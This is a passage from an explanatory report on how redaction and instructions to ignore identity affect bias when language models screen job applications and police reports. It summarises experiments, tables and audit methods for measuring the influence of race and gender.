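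Sklansky argues that an imperfect instruction may still be good enough if the errors it leaves are small compared with the other errors in a trial. This standard is reasonable for a stray remark in one case, but less reassuring for an employer who screens thousands of applications, because a small remaining bias against women would disadvantage them every time.

### Choosing not to see

Recruiters can avoid the problem by declining to see the information. In *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*, Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023) tested what makes people more willing to do this. They asked 798 Americans with hiring experience to imagine filling a job at their own workplace and gave them a checklist of seven facts they could choose to see about the applicants. Five concerned qualifications, such as skills and work experience. The other two, which could cause bias, were either race and gender or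 a name and a photograph.

The researchers varied the instructions at random. Some participants ticked what they wanted to see and others ticked what they wanted to leave out. Some chose for themselves and others for a colleague who would do the screening. The table shows how often participants chose to reveal the potentially biasing facts.

| Comparison | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
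| How they chose | 22.3% when ticking what to see | 32.1% when ticking what to leave out |
| Who would see the facts | 21.4% for a colleague | 32.9% for themselves |
| Type of fact | 17.0% for race and gender | 37.3% for a name and photograph |

Asking people to request each fact raised the rate of self-blinding from about 68 to 78 per cent. It barely reduced their interest in qualifications, which about nine in ten wanted to see either way. People chose differently for a colleague than for themselves, which fits earlier findings that people think they are less biased than others.

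The third comparison shows a weakness in letting people choose what they see. A name and photograph usually reveal gender and often suggest race, yet participants asked for them more than twice as often as for race and gender. Even when they had to request each item, they chose to reveal the name or photograph 31 per cent of the time. Fath and colleagues suggest training managers to recognise less obvious sources of bias, and asking them what a colleague should see before they choose what to see themselves.

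The experiment measured what information people asked to see, but not whom they would have hired. Some participants may have wanted to know an applicant's race or gender to help disadvantaged groups, as some French employers apparently did when they could see who the candidates were. More self-blinding would not necessarily have improved those participants' decisions.

### Adapting the experiments for language models

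These results suggest the hypothesis that telling a language model to ignore a name will reduce the name's influence without removing it, but they cannot confirm it. Reactance depends on a person's wish to decide freely, and the white-bear effect depends on how people monitor their own thoughts. A model might fail for other reasons, such as associations learned in training, or it might succeed where people fail.

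The designs of these experiments are easier to apply to AI models than the explanations for their results. An employer can give a model the same application with gender removed, with gender visible, and with gender visible plus an instruction to ignore it. Because a fresh copy of the model can score each version, the employer can measure the error for each applicant, whereas the experiments on jurors and judges measure only average effects.

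When Wistrich and colleagues tested how settlement demands affected judges' damages awards, a low demand lowered the awards and a high demand raised them. An employer could also test in both directions, using cues expected to raise a score as well as cues expected to lower it. This would make it easier to tell whether an instruction makes the model disregard the cue or simply makes it more generous. The employer could also vary the reason given for ignoring gender, or let the model request facts from a checklist like the one Fath and colleagues used.

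Suppose Maria Keller's application scores 70 with her gender removed, 66 with it visible and 69 with it visible but the AI told to ignore it. The instruction reduces the error from 4 points to 1, so a quarter of the original influence remains. This fraction is unreliable when gender had little effect without the instruction. If the visible score had been 69.5, the same one-point error would be 200 per cent of the original influence. An audit should therefore also report the error in points.

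## Tests of what redacted files still reveal

A decision-maker who never learns an applicant's gender doesn't have to disregard it, but deleting the obvious signs of gender may not hide it. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained a tool for rating job applicants on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", which also appears in Maria Keller's line about women's rugby. Amazon's engineers made the tool neutral to particular terms, but they could not be sure it wouldn't sort applicants by gender in other ways, and the company abandoned it.

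In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga and colleagues trained models to predict people's occupations from almost 400,000 online biographies, with and without first names and pronouns. Deleting these words reduced the differences in how accurate the models were for men and women but did not eliminate them.

Both cases involve models trained for one task on data in which gender was related to the outcome. An employer who gives redacted applications to a general language model faces two separate questions: what the model could still infer from the file, and whether that inference changes the decision.

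### From deleted fields to rewritten documents

The simplest form of redaction deletes whole fields, such as the name, photograph and nationality. Software can do this reliably if every file has the same layout, but the free text is left untouched, so a covering letter may still refer to "Ms Keller".

A more thorough method searches the text itself. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) built such a system for the police reports that prosecutors read when deciding whether to charge a suspect. It combined fixed search patterns with named entity recognition, which finds the people and places mentioned in a text. The patterns had to distinguish a "Black male" from a "black car", and a street called Main Street from the ordinary word "main". The system replaced each detail with a label such as "Victim 1" and kept each person's label the same throughout, so prosecutors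 could still follow who had done what.

Language models can use context to make these distinctions. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested their own system, bc2. It extracts the text of a report, then uses GPT-4.1 first to find the narrative and then to replace names, mentions of race, physical descriptions and locations with labels. To catch unwanted changes, the software rejects the result if more than about 10 per cent of the characters, not counting the labels, differ from the original. The table shows how many of 1,067 police narratives still contained at least one name after each system redacted them.

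| Redaction system | Narratives with a name left |
|---|---|
| None | 97.8% |
| Search patterns from 2019, not adapted to local reports | 95.5% |
| Microsoft Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| OpenAI GABRIEL, using GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2, first version | 11.1% |
| bc2, revised version | 2.1% |

This test fails a report of any length if a single name is missed. That strictness is right, because one name can reveal what all the other redactions were hiding. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues checked 30 reports from the area their patterns were written for, the system caught 97 per cent of the details it should have redacted. Each report contained about 100 such details, so the system missed about three per report.

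Walia and colleagues improved bc2 by studying its mistakes. The first version missed police abbreviations, such as "W/F" for a white woman, and passages in foreign languages. The revised version replaces those passages with a marked English translation. Because the team used the same reports to find the mistakes and to measure the improvement, the revised version may do somewhat worse on new reports.

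The most thorough form of redaction rewrites the whole document, for example by turning a CV into a standard account of skills and experience. Rewriting can remove a person's style and choice of words as well as their name. However, a model that rewrites an unredacted document still has the name in its input.

### Why redaction has to come before a summary

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, examined this risk in résumé summaries, which some hiring systems produce before a recruiter or a second model judges the applicant. They gave four language models invented résumés and real job postings, changing only the applicant's name to suggest one of eight combinations of race and gender. The models wrote nearly a million summaries, each with three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job.

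None of the summaries contained a surname or a gendered pronoun, and 99.6 per cent left out the first name. The factual sentences changed little when the name changed, but the fourth sentence sometimes changed in emphasis. In one case, a model described an applicant for a chief executive post as having "the ability to direct staff" when the name suggested an Asian woman, and described the same applicant as having "staff management" and "fiscal accountability" experience when the name suggested a Black man. The second description sounds more like experience of being in charge.

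Nghiem and colleagues then had two models score the applicants out of ten. For every pair of names attached to the same résumé, they checked whether only one version scored 6 or higher. The summaries in this table came from Gemma, the model whose fourth sentence varied most.

| What the judging model read | Pairs with different outcomes, GPT-4o-mini judging | Pairs with different outcomes, Gemma judging |
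|---|---|---|
| The résumé, with the name | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| The full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Only the fourth sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |

When the judging models read résumés with names, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence, it showed no significant difference between groups, but individual outcomes depended more on the name that the summarising model had seen. An audit that compared only group averages would miss this dependence.

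Much of this instability has little to do with names. In 72 to 88 per cent of the cases where the fourth sentence changed sharply after a name swap, it also changed sharply when the same model summarised the same résumé a second time with the same name. The four models were also small or old by current standards, so the effect may be larger or smaller in newer ones. Still, an employer loses nothing by deleting Maria Keller's name and pronouns before any model reads her application, and her name then cannot influence the summary. The finished summary probably won't contain her name, so editing it at that stage would not undo any influence the name had on the assessment.

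### Police reports without race

The largest use of automated redaction is in California, where a 2022 law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a report that omits names and any mention of race or skin colour. They then review the case in the ordinary way. The law exempts some crimes, including homicide, hate crimes and domestic violence, according to GovTech, a publication on technology in government. Prosecutors used the redaction tool bc2 on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

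Walia and colleagues measured how much these reports still reveal about race. A language model rated the clues in 1,445 reports, such as names, places, clothing and ways of speaking, and a statistical model used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was non-white. The researchers then removed groups of clues, assuming that the redaction had missed nothing. They measured the predictions by AUC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a report about a non-white person above one about a white person from the same county. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

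| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| The full report | 0.821 |
| Everything except what the law removes | 0.702 |
| Everything except what bc2 removes | 0.627 |
| Only the alleged offence, county population and basic features of the text | 0.529 |

The last row is a realistic minimum, because a prosecutor has to know the alleged offence and already knows the county. The figure for the full report is 0.292 higher. Redacting only what the law lists removes about 41 per cent of this difference. The bc2 tool also redacts locations, hairstyles, and hair and eye colour, which raises the reduction to about 66 per cent. About a third of the avoidable information about race therefore remains even when bc2 redacts perfectly. The uncertainty ranges for the two middle figures overlap slightly, so the exact benefit of the extra deletions is unclear.

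How much a redacted report reveals also depends on who reads it. In Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' earlier pilot, a member of the research team tried to tell from redacted reports whether a case involved a Black suspect, and reached an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70, depending on the task. A model given only the alleged crime reached 0.63, so the redacted reports gave this reader little information about race beyond the alleged crime. But a model trained on the redacted reports reached 0.75. Computational Policy Lab's *Blind charging* describes the redaction as "close to the theoretical limit", which fits the human reader's result better than the model's. An organisation that tests its redaction on people may therefore underestimate what an AI screener can infer.

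The pilot found no clear effect on decisions. Prosecutors eventually charged 57 per cent of cases that had a redacted review and 52 per cent of the others, a difference that was not significant after adjusting for the type of case and other factors. The office had shown little sign of racial bias beforehand, so there may have been nothing for redaction to correct. *Blind Justice*, a trial registration by Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023), describes plans for a much larger randomised test with 49,000 cases at five sites. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the researchers had recently concluded a randomised trial, but did not give its results.

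### What a résumé reveals without a name

In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested résumés that had no names but kept the personal details that often appear at the end. They collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore and had a language model write a résumé for each, with minor weaknesses so that added details could raise a score as well as lower it. They then added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested the candidate was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. One version for Chinese men listed Mandarin, a robotics club, volunteer electronics repairs and building computers. One for Malay women listed Malay, traditional dance, teaching dance to children and performing at weddings. Each job had 41 résumés, five for each of the eight groups and one without the section, for a total of 4,100.

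The tested models could easily identify the groups. Their F1 scores, averaged across groups, were at least 0.925 for ethnicity and 0.911 for gender. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and both wrong identifications and missed cases lower it. With one model, Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers also removed the four kinds of detail one after another.

| Details left in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
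|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages only | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |

The model inferred gender mainly from activities and hobbies, and partly from volunteering. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity, and accuracy fell to 0.13 when they were removed too. But the experiment always removed languages last, so the 0.13 applies to résumés with no personal details left. The experiment did not test what happens if an employer deletes only the languages and leaves in other details, such as volunteering at a mosque.

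People can make these inferences too. When 32 working professionals in Singapore saw all four kinds of detail, they scored 0.96 for gender and 1.00 for ethnicity.

Tan and colleagues then tested 18 models in two hiring settings. In the direct comparison, a model chose between a résumé with personal details and the same résumé without them, or declared a tie. A tie counted as half a win, and each pair appeared in both orders. In the scoring test, the model rated every résumé separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded how often each group had at least one résumé with the top score for the job. They ranked the eight groups from 1 (best) to 8.

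| | Direct comparison | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Best average rank | Chinese men, 1.32 | Chinese men, 2.25 |
| Worst average rank | Indian candidates, 6.58 to 6.64 | Malay women, 6.64 |
| Men compared with women | Higher among Chinese and Caucasian candidates, lower among Indian and Malay ones | Higher in all four ethnic groups |

Chinese and Caucasian candidates generally ranked above Malay and Indian ones in both settings, with an average gap of 6 to 7 percentage points between the best and worst groups in each. In occupations with a balance of men and women, every group did better with the extra section than without it. Chinese versions won 65 per cent of direct comparisons against the résumé without details, Caucasian versions 61 per cent, Malay versions 59 per cent and Indian versions 58 per cent.

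Some of the gap might reflect skills, since a robotics club could suggest technical ability. To check, Tan and colleagues repeated the direct comparison on four models, using résumés that differed only in the languages listed. The version with Chinese languages did best with all four, though the gap between the best and worst versions ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 percentage points depending on the model. None of the jobs required a particular language, but about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so Mandarin could reasonably count as a useful skill. The languages listed did affect decisions, but the test can't separate ethnic bias from credit for a skill.

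### Holding languages constant

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, ran the test that Tan and colleagues' order of removal had left out. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all listing English under languages. Only the description of community work, activities and interests varied, suggesting an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through explicit, moderate or faint cues. Two texts for each combination of background and cue strength, plus a control without cues, made 31 versions of each résumé, or 620 in total.

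Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, identified the intended background 75.7 per cent of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit. With faint cues, the best model was right 69.0 per cent of the time and the worst 8.6 per cent, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing at random among the five backgrounds. Deleting the languages from a résumé therefore does not reliably hide ethnicity. The overall figure depends on the mix of strong and faint cues, so it is not an estimate for real applications.

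The models could usually identify a candidate's background, but it barely affected their assessments. Chen and Xiao estimated that any score difference between minority and Anglo candidates that was shared by the models was less than 0.13 points out of 100. They also asked the models for yes-or-no shortlisting decisions, but most models shortlisted everyone, so those decisions could not reveal a bias.

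An average gap of 0.13 points could still change a few outcomes. If scores are whole numbers, it might mean 13 minority applicants in 100 lose one point each. If one applicant in 20 has exactly the score needed for an interview, about 6 or 7 in every 1,000 minority applicants would lose their interview.

### Forced choices and top scores

Chen and Xiao also showed how an audit can make a slight preference look like severe discrimination. When they made models choose between a minority candidate and an equally qualified Anglo one, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, less than half the four-fifths threshold. The disparity disappeared when they allowed ties. In the wider set of comparisons, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94 per cent of the time when allowed to.

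Banning ties can lower the ratio of minority to Anglo wins even when the model's assessment of the candidates stays the same. In an invented example, a model compares 100 pairs, declares 94 ties, prefers the Anglo candidate four times and prefers the minority candidate twice. Counting each tie as half a win gives the Anglo candidates 51 wins and the minority candidates 49, a ratio of 0.96. If the employer bans ties, a preference that was too slight to prevent a tie now decides those 94 pairs, 68 for the Anglo candidate and 26 for the minority candidate. The totals become 72 and 28, and the ratio falls to 0.39.

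Forced choices are also sensitive to details unrelated to identity. The models overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first, and they preferred résumés with an extra section to those without one. The results also depend on which résumés are compared. When the alternative was a résumé without the section, the models chose the versions for the five backgrounds between 58.8 and 63.4 per cent of the time. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest was 0.93, compared with 0.39 for the same models in another forced-choice test.

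Still, employers that make the model choose between candidates should not dismiss a forced-choice result. If the model has to pick between two equal candidates for one interview place, even a faint preference decides who gets it. An audit should use the same rule on ties as the real system. Employers can avoid the problem by breaking ties at random.

Tan and colleagues allowed ties and showed each pair in both orders, so their direct comparison does not have this flaw. A general preference for fuller résumés explains why all eight groups beat the version without personal details, but not why Chinese candidates beat it more often than Indian candidates.

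Their scoring test is more open to doubt, because counting top scores magnifies small differences. If 39 of the 40 versions with personal details score 78 and one scores 79, one group gets the top score for that job and the other seven do not. In most cases, a group's average score was within 2 per cent of the model's overall average, or about 1.4 points on a score of 70. Yet groups achieved the top score for only about 30 per cent of jobs on average, compared with 100 per cent if scoring were consistent. If one randomly chosen version per job scored a point above the rest, every group would average 12.5 per cent without any bias. The shortfall from 100 per cent therefore shows that the scores are inconsistent, and only the differences between groups can show bias.

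When Chen and Xiao counted top scores, the results were too imprecise to be useful, and the order of the groups changed from model to model. Tan and colleagues' 18 models agreed more closely, so pure chance is an unlikely explanation. But all 18 read the same five lists of details for each group, so a few attractive entries, such as the robotics club, could have helped the same group every time.

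The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Languages affected decisions in Singapore even when nothing else varied, while Chen and Xiao held languages constant. Differences in languages are therefore a plausible explanation for the conflicting results, but it is unproven because the studies also used different models, jobs and ethnic groups.

### Testing for inference and for influence

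How well a redacted cue can be recovered from the rest of the file affects how much of a penalty can return, as the R² result showed. But a recoverable cue doesn't necessarily change the decision, so an employer needs one test of whether the cue can be recovered and another of whether it changes the decision.

To measure how well gender can be recovered from redacted applications, the employer needs a sample of them and a separate record of the applicants' gender. It asks a fresh copy of the model to guess the gender from each file, once with "cannot tell" as an option and once without. It then compares the results with guesses based on the job alone, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues did with the alleged crime. If 80 per cent of applicants for payroll jobs are women, a model can be right 80 per cent of the time by always guessing "woman", so only accuracy above that comes from cues that redaction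 missed.

The employer can run a paired test to measure how much one cue left in a redacted file influences screening. For Maria Keller, it could submit one version with a women's rugby team and another with a men's team. It should use the same prompt and cut-off as in real screening, and score each version several times because the same file may get different scores. A third version, with a different sport but the same implied gender, would show how much the score moves when an unrelated detail changes. The employer should repeat this over many applications, then report the average difference in points and how many decisions changed.

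The model may identify Maria Keller's gender from the rugby line but still give the women's and men's versions the same scores. In that case, the employer has no immediate need to delete the line, though it should test again whenever it changes the model or the prompt. If the women's version scores lower, deleting or rewording the line should help.

### What deeper redaction costs

A redacted police report needs to hide the suspect's race but still give the prosecutor useful information. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues left the victim's sex in the report because it can help show whether a fight was one-sided. Walia and colleagues argue for keeping a victim's exact words even when the dialect suggests someone's race, since changing a quotation would change the evidence.

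California's two-stage review lessens this drawback, because prosecutors see the whole file before they make a final decision. In the pilot, they had to give written reasons for changing their initial decision. They recommended charges in 68 per cent of cases after reading the redacted report, but filed them in 57 per cent after the full review. They changed their minds in 144 of 416 cases. The full file also contained photographs, videos and later reports, so the changes do not show how much the redacted details mattered. The researchers say that removing personal details might make prosecutors harsher towards everyone. Walia and colleagues add that where most suspects come from one disadvantaged group, a prosecutor might assume that every anonymous suspect does too.

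Redaction also costs money. San Francisco's district attorney told the authorities that her office could not start race-blind charging without an estimated $1.4 million for software and about seven more staff, according to Law360. In August 2026 the Commission on State Mandates approved a claim by three local governments over the race-blind charging law (*Race-Blind Charging*, 2026). Local governments use such claims to seek repayment from the state for duties it has imposed on them.

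For job applications, how much useful information redaction removes depends on the job. Hobbies are weak evidence of how well someone runs a payroll, so an employer could delete the whole personal section and lose little. It should then delete the section for every applicant, because models in both résumé studies favoured applications with the section over those without it. Alternatively, it could replace "captain of the women's rugby team" with "captain of a university sports team", which keeps the evidence of leadership and removes the reference to gender.

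Languages are harder to redact because they can be real qualifications. An employer hiring someone to serve Mandarin-speaking customers needs to know whether each applicant speaks Mandarin. It can replace the list of languages with a statement of whether the applicant meets the language requirement. A model may still infer ethnicity from that statement, but applicants will no longer gain or lose points for languages the job does not need.

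## Experiments that tell language models to ignore identity

An employer who can't remove every cue to Maria Keller's gender can still tell the model to disregard them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the first large tests of such instructions, and the results were encouraging.

### Two experiments from 2023

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked models to advise a law professor on whether to admit a student to an oversubscribed class. Each prompt gave the student's race, sex, undergraduate grades and entrance exam score, using data from a 1990s survey of US law students. The researchers described every student once as Black and once as white, and compared how likely the model was to answer "yes". In a second version of the prompt, the professor asked for recommendations "in no way based on the race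 or gender of the student". In a third, the model also reasoned about how to avoid discrimination before answering.

Without the instruction, a model with 52 billion parameters (numbers set during training) was about 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students. With it, the model was about 5 points more likely to admit them. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, was 3 points less likely to admit Black students without the instruction, but 7 points more likely when it received the instruction and reasoned before deciding.

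The result also depended on how long the developer had trained the model on human feedback, meaning people's preferences between answers. After 50 steps of this training, the largest model was still 15 points less likely to admit Black students despite the instruction. After about 600 steps the gap was zero, and after 1,000 steps the model favoured Black students by 10 points. The same instruction could therefore correct too little or too much, depending on training that an employer does not control.

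Ganguli and colleagues concluded that models become capable of moral self-correction at about 22 billion parameters, when they can both follow instructions and grasp ideas such as discrimination. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models lack the moral sensitivity that self-correction would require.

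Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, covered many more kinds of decision. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about matters such as loans, job offers and visas, in which "yes" was always the better outcome for the person. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 prompts for Claude 2.0. Without an instruction to ignore identity, Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60.

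They measured these differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". A score of 1 for a group means that if the probability of "yes" is 50 per cent for the reference person (a white man of 60), it is 73 per cent for a similar member of the group.

The researchers tried many additions to the prompt, including pleas not to discriminate that repeated the word "really" up to four times. In one of the most effective, they told the model that using protected characteristics was illegal. In another, they said the profile included these characteristics only because of "a technical quirk in our system" and asked the model to make the decision it would make if they had been redacted. Each reduced the average score to about 0.15, a level that would raise a 50 per cent chance of "yes" to about 54 per cent.

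Decisions made with these two instructions correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, which Tamkin and colleagues took as a sign that the instructions had not distorted the model's judgement. But a correlation stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, so it cannot show whether the model became more lenient overall. It also measured agreement with decisions that were themselves biased. Neither experiment compared the instructed decisions with blinded ones, so the main evidence of success was a small gap between groups. Christian and Mazor later made that comparison and found that telling models to ignore information did not bring their decisions closer to blinded ones.

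### Which way newer models lean

How much an instruction has to correct depends on how biased the model is without it, and that bias has changed since 2023. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. For each advertisement, they ran four paired tests with distinctively Black and white names. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview, and did not mention fairness. The experiment produced 24,024 pairs per model for race and twice as many for gender.

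The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the thirteen later models, none significantly favoured white names and nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although the two smallest gaps are no longer significant after correction for the number of models tested. The results for gender were similar, as these six models show.

| Model | Race gap in points | Gender gap in points |
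|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 for Black names | No clear gap |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first pushed models past neutral and later brought some of them back towards it. This is plausible, but the comparison relies on a single earlier model. Many of the others are small, inexpensive versions, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning in the GPT-5 models.

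Swapping the name changed Llama-3.1-8B's decision in 3,643 pairs (15 per cent), but most of those changes cancelled out, leaving a gap of only 3 points.

An employer's choice of instruction depends partly on which group the model favours. Asking it not to be biased against minorities might suit a model that favours white names, but could add to the bias of one that already favours Black names. Asking the model to imagine a redacted file doesn't single out either group, and in Tamkin and colleagues' experiment it reduced bias both for and against groups.

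Audits have had trouble keeping up with new model releases. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (November 2026) compared a specialised screening model with frontier language models on 572 CVs and 11 job descriptions. The paper used only two names per group and warns that its results do not certify any model as fair for hiring. It advises employers to test models on their own applicants' data and repeat the tests after every update.

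### Salary estimates that favour men

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a bias in the other direction. They turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into twelve applications, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The work history, education and skills stayed the same, but the male and female versions had different names, titles, pronouns and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models then estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness.

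In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received higher estimates on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. The gap was smaller for three models and larger for the other two when they were described as experts with fairness training rather than as ordinary recruiters.

The researchers also varied the clause that told the model whether to base the salary on the name only, the name and pronouns, or the entire profile. The model received the full application every time. The table shows how much higher the estimates for men were when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter.

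| Model | Name only | Name and pronouns | Entire profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.9% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek | 4.5% | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| Llama | 1.3% | 0.4% (not significant) | 2.2% |
| Mistral | 4.3% | 4.4% | 2.1% |

Across both roles, "name only" produced a larger gap than "entire profile" in eight of the ten combinations. Keita and colleagues caution that this wording may invite a model to rely on the name, so it does not test whether a model can ignore identity when told to. The comparison does show that changing only one clause of the prompt can roughly double the influence of gender. An employer who asks for a quick judgement from the top of an application could accidentally increase the influence of gender in this way.

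A further experiment with 300 résumés and four of the models separated the effect of the name, title and pronouns from that of the descriptive words. The words associated with men raised the pay estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, by 1.03 to 2.85 per cent. A male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four combinations, where they accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap. A model that follows an instruction to ignore gender might therefore still estimate lower pay for the "empathetic" candidate, because the instruction doesn't tell it to ignore the adjective. Deleting the name would also leave the adjective in the résumé.

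### Why the task can reverse the result

The DeepSeek models in the two experiments favoured different genders. DeepSeek-V3.1 invited women to interview 2.12 percentage points more often than men, while the model in the salary experiment estimated higher salaries for men. The descriptive words do not fully explain this difference, because the model acting as an ordinary recruiter still estimated 1.47 per cent more for men when only the name, title and pronouns differed. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, and they also gave it different tasks.

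A salary estimate is partly a prediction about a labour market in which men earn more than women, whereas an interview decision is a recommendation about how to treat someone. A model that has learned about pay gaps from its training text, and has also learned to avoid discriminating against women, could therefore favour men when estimating salaries and women when choosing whom to interview. Neither experiment tested this explanation. If it is right, an instruction to ignore gender would have to lower men's salary estimates relative to women's and lower women's interview rates relative to men's. Testing the instruction on one task would not show whether it works on the other.

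*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran in hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the applications differed only by name. None of the 36 preplanned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants affected the results about as much as the applicants' identity did. The paper also describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues, which used 14.8 million prompts to show that different cues for the same group can change the size and even the direction of the measured bias. A model that treats the name "Maria" fairly may therefore still react to "she/her" or to membership of a women's rugby team.

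### Sensitivity to wording

An instruction to ignore gender also draws attention to gender. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) studied the effect of mentioning gender without telling the model to ignore it. They gave six open models short texts about a person with, for example, long hair or a moustache, and measured how likely each model was to continue with "he", "she" or "they". Some versions of the prompt mentioned gender or looked more like a test question.

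They measured the shift between two versions as half the sum of the absolute changes in the three probabilities. If "he" falls from 0.8 to 0.3, "they" rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and "she" stays at 0.1, the shift is 0.5. Most models shifted by about 0.5 on average, usually from "he" towards "they". Choosing pronouns is much simpler than judging a job application, but the result suggests that a model may behave differently in an obvious bias test than in everyday use. It also means that an instruction could change a model's answers merely by mentioning gender.

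Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, tested instructions to avoid bias on multiple-choice questions that can elicit stereotyped answers. One question describes a man and a woman who are late for a board meeting and asks which of them was the secretary. The correct answer is that there is not enough information. They combined 12 instructions with 10 layouts that differed in small ways, such as whether the options had capital or lower-case letters.

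Some of the instructions reduced bias and others increased it. The researchers ranked the 12 instructions by how well they worked in each layout, and compared the rankings using a coefficient that is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. For one model, Gemma2-9B-Inst, the coefficient ranged from −0.68 to 0.70 across pairs of layouts on questions where the text contained the answer. For some pairs, the instructions that worked best in one layout were mostly among the worst in the other. An employer therefore cannot assume that an instruction that worked in a published test will work in its own prompt.

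The wording of the job advertisement can have a similar effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in the advertisement led models to favour candidates who were not white, while language about "cultural fit" led models to penalise them. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the employer.

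*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording to rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it unexpectedly. That criticism applies to tests with a correct answer, but less to a screening system, where a change from "yes" to "no" changes the applicant's outcome whatever the scoring method. *Unmasking Style Sensitivity* (2025) found that changes of style alone could move some bias scores by more than 20 per cent. Tamkin and colleagues found steadier results when they rewrote their questions in six ways, including as bulleted lists, in emotional language and with typing errors. The size of Claude 2.0's bias changed, but its direction mostly did not.

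### Reactions to identity and reactions to any edit

If a model's answer can change with the layout, it can also change when a researcher swaps a name, for reasons that have nothing to do with race or gender. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Compared to What?*, using 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9 per cent of the time. Rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed the answer 14.1 per cent of the time, and the difference between the two rates was not significant. The first figure alone would look like strong evidence of gender bias.

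Their remedy is a neutral-edit control. The researcher first measures how much of the text the gender swap alters, then has a language model reword about the same share of the original while keeping its meaning. For each file, the researcher compares how much the two edits change the answer, and counts an effect of gender only if the swap changes answers significantly more. The two edits must be similar in size because rewording more of the text changes more answers. On one medical question, rewording 5 per cent of the text changed 6 per cent of answers, while rewording 60 per cent changed 14 per cent.

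When Yang and colleagues added this control to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and none involved gender. They also ran Tamkin and colleagues' questions on two Llama models. Some gaps were as large as 1 on the log-odds scale, but none of the 14 comparisons between groups was distinguishable from the effect of rewording. This does not overturn the result for Claude 2.0, a different model. With only 70 questions, the test could also miss moderate biases.

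Repeating the same prompt several times is not an adequate substitute for the rewording control. In the medical study, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model produced more change than repetition did, but only 2 of those 14 produced more change than rewording did.

The control can still detect real bias. Yang and colleagues gave a model some biographies from the 2019 study *Bias in Bios* and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The model was usually so confident that this rarely changed its answer, and gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewordings did. In a screening system, such a shift would matter mainly for applicants close to the cut-off.

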